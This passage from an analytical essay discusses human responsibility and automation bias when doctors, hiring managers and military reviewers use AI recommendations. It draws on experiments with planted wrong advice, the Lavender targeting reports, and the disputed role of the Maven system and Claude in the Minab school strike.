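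Suppose a system recommends treatment for half of all patients, and a doctor follows its advice 95% of the time, whether or not it recommends treatment. The doctor then also treats half of all patients, so the entropy of the decision, H(X), is 1 bit. Once an observer knows the advice, the only uncertainty left is whether the doctor will depart from it, which happens 5% of the time. The remaining entropy is 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29 bits, so about 29% of the uncertainty in the decision comes from the doctor.

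| How often the doctor follows the advice | Doctor's share |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 95% | 0.29 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 70% | 0.88 |
| 50% | 1 |

The share measures causal contribution, not blame. A doctor who examines every patient carefully and always agrees with the system scores 0, the same as one who clicks "accept" without reading. A doctor who ignores the system and tosses a coin scores 1. The share is also an average, so it can be tiny even if the doctor matters a great deal in a few cases. A doctor who overrules the system for one patient in a hundred scores about 0.08, even if that patient is the man with heart failure.

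Douer and Meyer tested the measure on 60 students in Tel Aviv, who played quality inspectors in a factory. Each student saw a rectangle on a screen and decided whether it represented a good or defective item. Defective items tended to be longer, but the lengths overlapped. A red or green light showed a system's classification. The lengths were easy to tell apart for half the students and hard for the other half. Every student worked with two systems, one that was right 87% of the time and one that was right 69% of the time. The table compares the students' actual share with that of an ideal user who combined both sources of information perfectly.

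| Student's own judgement | System | Ideal share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Weak | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Strong | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| Strong | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

The students with weak judgement and an accurate system kept nearly four times the share they should have. They would have done better to ignore the rectangles and copy the light. People can therefore fail by relying on a system too little as well as too much. However, these students learned after every decision whether they had been right, and doctors seldom get that feedback.

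The ideal shares are more troubling for anyone who wants a person to carry the responsibility, because the more a system outperforms its user, the less a sensible user contributes, even if the user still formally decides. Douer and Meyer conclude that putting a human in the loop doesn't guarantee a meaningful contribution. A user who contributes little can still answer for the policy of trusting the system, but not for a particular diagnosis.

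### When the system shows its reasoning

Baum and colleagues proposed that explanations could restore responsibility, because a person who sees a system's reasons can recognise a bad one. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested how people use such reasons when they have information the system lacks.

The 752 participants acted as hiring managers. Each candidate had scores from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit. A fixed formula, which gave the most weight to personality fit, determined whether hiring the candidate was correct. The participants learned from ten past decisions. In the first 20 rounds they saw only education and experience, the same scores the AI saw. In the next 20 they also saw personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI couldn't see it. In every round they made their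 own decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then decided again. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct answer.

A third of the participants saw only the message "AI is thinking" before the recommendation. The others also saw the AI's reasoning, in a brief or a longer version.

| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
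| Agreed with the AI, knowing more than it did | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra knowledge (percentage points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

People did use what they knew, since they agreed with the AI less often once they could see personality fit. But those who had read its reasoning kept its answer more often, although that reasoning could not make up for the missing score. The effect is modest, and it may be slightly smaller than the last row suggests because the reasoning had helped people a little in the first 20 rounds, leaving them less to gain in the next 20.

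The experiment is also relevant to the proposal that doctors should reach their own diagnosis before they see the system's. The participants always decided first, and reading the AI's reasoning still moved them towards its answer. Deciding first may have weakened this effect, but it didn't prevent it.

None of this refutes Baum and colleagues, who didn't claim that people would always use such reasons well. An explanation gives Herbert what he needs to spot discrimination, so others can fairly criticise him if he misses it. But if the explanation also makes him more inclined to agree with the system, he becomes both easier to blame and slightly more likely to go wrong. Chen and colleagues note that real experts might behave differently. A doctor may have more confidence in what she knows about a patient, or may find an argument in her own field's jargon more persuasive.

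### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and ordinary reference sources. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

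Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. Doctors with sound advice averaged 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for those with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Doctors with sound advice also put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the others. Since the advice differed in only three cases, the gap in those three was probably about 29 points. Looking at the advice was optional, and about 70% of doctors in each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

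The trial can't show whether the training helped, because everyone had it. It also didn't include doctors who worked without AI, so some of the gap may be due to the second group missing out on help rather than being harmed by the errors. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong recommendations made them significantly less accurate than they were with no AI. The review also reports that people defer more when advice is harder to check.

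Experience only partly protects doctors from wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the shares were 82.3% and 45.5%. These results show how much wrong advice can mislead doctors, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens in a clinic, because a tool that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases would be a poor one.

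Automation bias doesn't by itself create a responsibility gap. Unlike Herbert, the doctors in Pakistan had the facts of each case in front of them, so they met the condition that a responsible person must be able to know what they are doing. They could judge for themselves but didn't always do so. Yet the more doctors an arrangement misleads, the harder it is to treat each of them as careless. If most trained professionals would accept the same wrong advice, it makes more sense to criticize whoever arranged for them to receive it in that form.

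The way AI advice is displayed can affect how well doctors reason with it. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, next to each recommendation, an accuracy rating with a green, amber or red light. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than those of the other doctors (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

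The rating was the average of scores from three other language models. The doctors were therefore relying partly on other models to decide when to distrust the first, and if all four missed swollen ankles, the light would be green. The improvement still has some value, because the light, like a colleague who says "look at this one again", leaves the doctor to do the looking. But the doctors saw the general warning and the light together, so the trial can't show whether the warning or the light caused the improvement, and a doctor who simply rejected everything marked red would have improved without judging anything.

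AI may have less influence in real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which a chatbot prepared material for specialists before they saw patients. The researchers trained a classifier to identify which notes came from doctors who had this material, and it did little better than chance. The two groups' notes also didn't differ significantly in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The researchers take this as strong evidence that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot. But the notes would also be similar if the chatbot mostly wrote what the doctors would have written anyway, and the trial didn't test this by planting errors in the chatbot's material.

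### Twenty seconds

The doctors in Pakistan had about 12 minutes for each case, but soldiers who review targets may have far less. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) distinguishes two causes of time pressure. Sometimes the situation imposes the limit. A nuclear missile usually arrives within 30 minutes of launch, and although AI might detect the launch sooner, officers would need extra time to verify the detection. In other cases, commanders create the pressure by expecting people to keep up with the machine.

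Their example of the second kind is Israel's reported use of AI to list bombing targets in Gaza. The account comes from the magazines +972 and Local Call, which relied on unnamed Israeli sources. One source said automation had raised the targeting division's output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. Another described spending about 20 seconds on each target marked by a system called Lavender, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The system reportedly made errors in about 10% of cases.

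A longer review wouldn't have helped much if the reviewer was only confirming the target's sex. Suppose Lavender marked 100 men, ten of whom had no real connection to a militant group. A reviewer who checked only their sex would approve all ten, whether the check took 20 seconds or 20 minutes. Amoroso and colleagues call this kind of review a "procedural façade of control". It would formally satisfy the Red Cross's position that a person must make the legal judgement about an attack, even though nobody had made that judgement.

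Incentives can also discourage judgement. The sources said that their superiors assessed them by how many targets they produced. Amoroso and colleagues add that operators can point to the system if they follow it, but take the blame if they overrule it and that turns out badly. Doctors may have some reason to fear the same blame, since the mock jurors were harsher on radiologists whom an AI had contradicted.

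Amoroso and colleagues recommend designing systems that slow people down when they make the most serious decisions, stating who is responsible for what, and training people to be sceptical. The Pakistani trial is a reason not to expect much from training alone.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, a missile attack hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. At least one of the missiles was American, according to the Associated Press (2026). EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

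The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside the base's perimeter. A wall separated the two by 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited by Air Force Times. Sources widely agree that the Americans used old information. Two sources told Reuters (2026) that the target files appeared to contain out-of-date intelligence, and Just Security, a legal journal, says that a preliminary military inquiry traced the error to outdated coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

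AI helped to choose targets in the war on Iran. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and to help choose weapons. Maven, made by Palantir, combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence. It can suggest targets and help people rank them. It also uses language models, including Anthropic's Claude, to summarise documents.

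Sources disagree about AI's role in this strike. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who blamed the analysts behind target lists built over many years. On this account, AI might have prevented the strike, because an internet search would have turned up the school. In September, Bloomberg reported on an unpublished Pentagon review. According to Erfan's (2026) summary, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, the review listed overreliance on AI as a contributing cause, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. Erfan's headline suggests that AI alone was to blame, which the summary doesn't support. EconoTimes says Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. The Pentagon had still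 not published its findings in late October.

These accounts don't have to conflict, because Maven could have recommended the building if analysts had mistakenly left it in a database as part of the base. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) warns that criticisms of one kind of military AI don't automatically apply to another, and it treats software that processes intelligence separately from software that nominates targets. Maven does both. If it only displayed the old entry, it worked much like a filing cabinet. If it recommended the site as a target, it gave advice, and the questions about the hospital's system apply to it too.

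Reports about Claude differ similarly. The New York Times (2026) says that Claude doesn't directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. The Decoder says that Claude, inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Neither report establishes that Claude had anything to do with the school.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported that month. If Anthropic doesn't know, any explanation of Claude's contribution would have to come from the Pentagon. David Petraeus, a retired US general, also believes that a human made the final decision. He is probably right,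 but people also made the final decision about Lavender's targets.

### What a reviewer could have judged

Military experts told Albergotti that people would have reviewed the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Nobody has published how many reviewers there were or how long they spent. If 50 people each worked 12 hours on 1,000 targets, each target would have received 36 minutes of review. In that time, a reviewer would have had to assess large amounts of intelligence, some of it several years old, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, which cites The Washington Post. The article also reports that hundreds of locations had been added to the lists in the preceding weeks.

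Even under considerable pressure, a reviewer could have discovered in thirty-six minutes that the building was a school. They could have searched for it on the internet, since the school had its own website and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. They could also have compared an old satellite photograph with a new one, which would have shown the new walls and a separate entrance.

But a reviewer needs a reason to look. Albergotti's sources said that anyone working from the old information without comparing photographs would have had little reason to doubt that this was a military site. Amoroso and colleagues describe the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's finding that people tend to build the best story they can from the information in front of them and treat missing information as though it didn't exist. The doctor who read a rationale that left out the ankles was in the same position.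 The hiring managers were better off because the researchers had told them what information the AI lacked.

A reviewer who receives a consistent but outdated file can judge whether it supports an attack, but needs a separate source of information, and an instruction to use it, to judge whether the file is still true. Commanders could have required a recent photograph and a search for every target. Checking 1,000 targets at an hour each would have taken 84 people one 12-hour day. Alternatively, the military could have attacked fewer sites at first. The base was a fixed installation that had probably been on US lists for years, so nobody had to hurry as they would with an incoming missile.

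This shifts much of the responsibility from the reviewer to the people who decided what reviewers would see and how fast they would work. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. Some officials may also have known about the problem. Three sources told CNN that senior officers ignored repeated warnings to recheck old target intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, adds that an analyst had recorded changes at the site in a note years earlier. The note was in a system that didn't share its contents with the others, and the people preparing the strike missed it.
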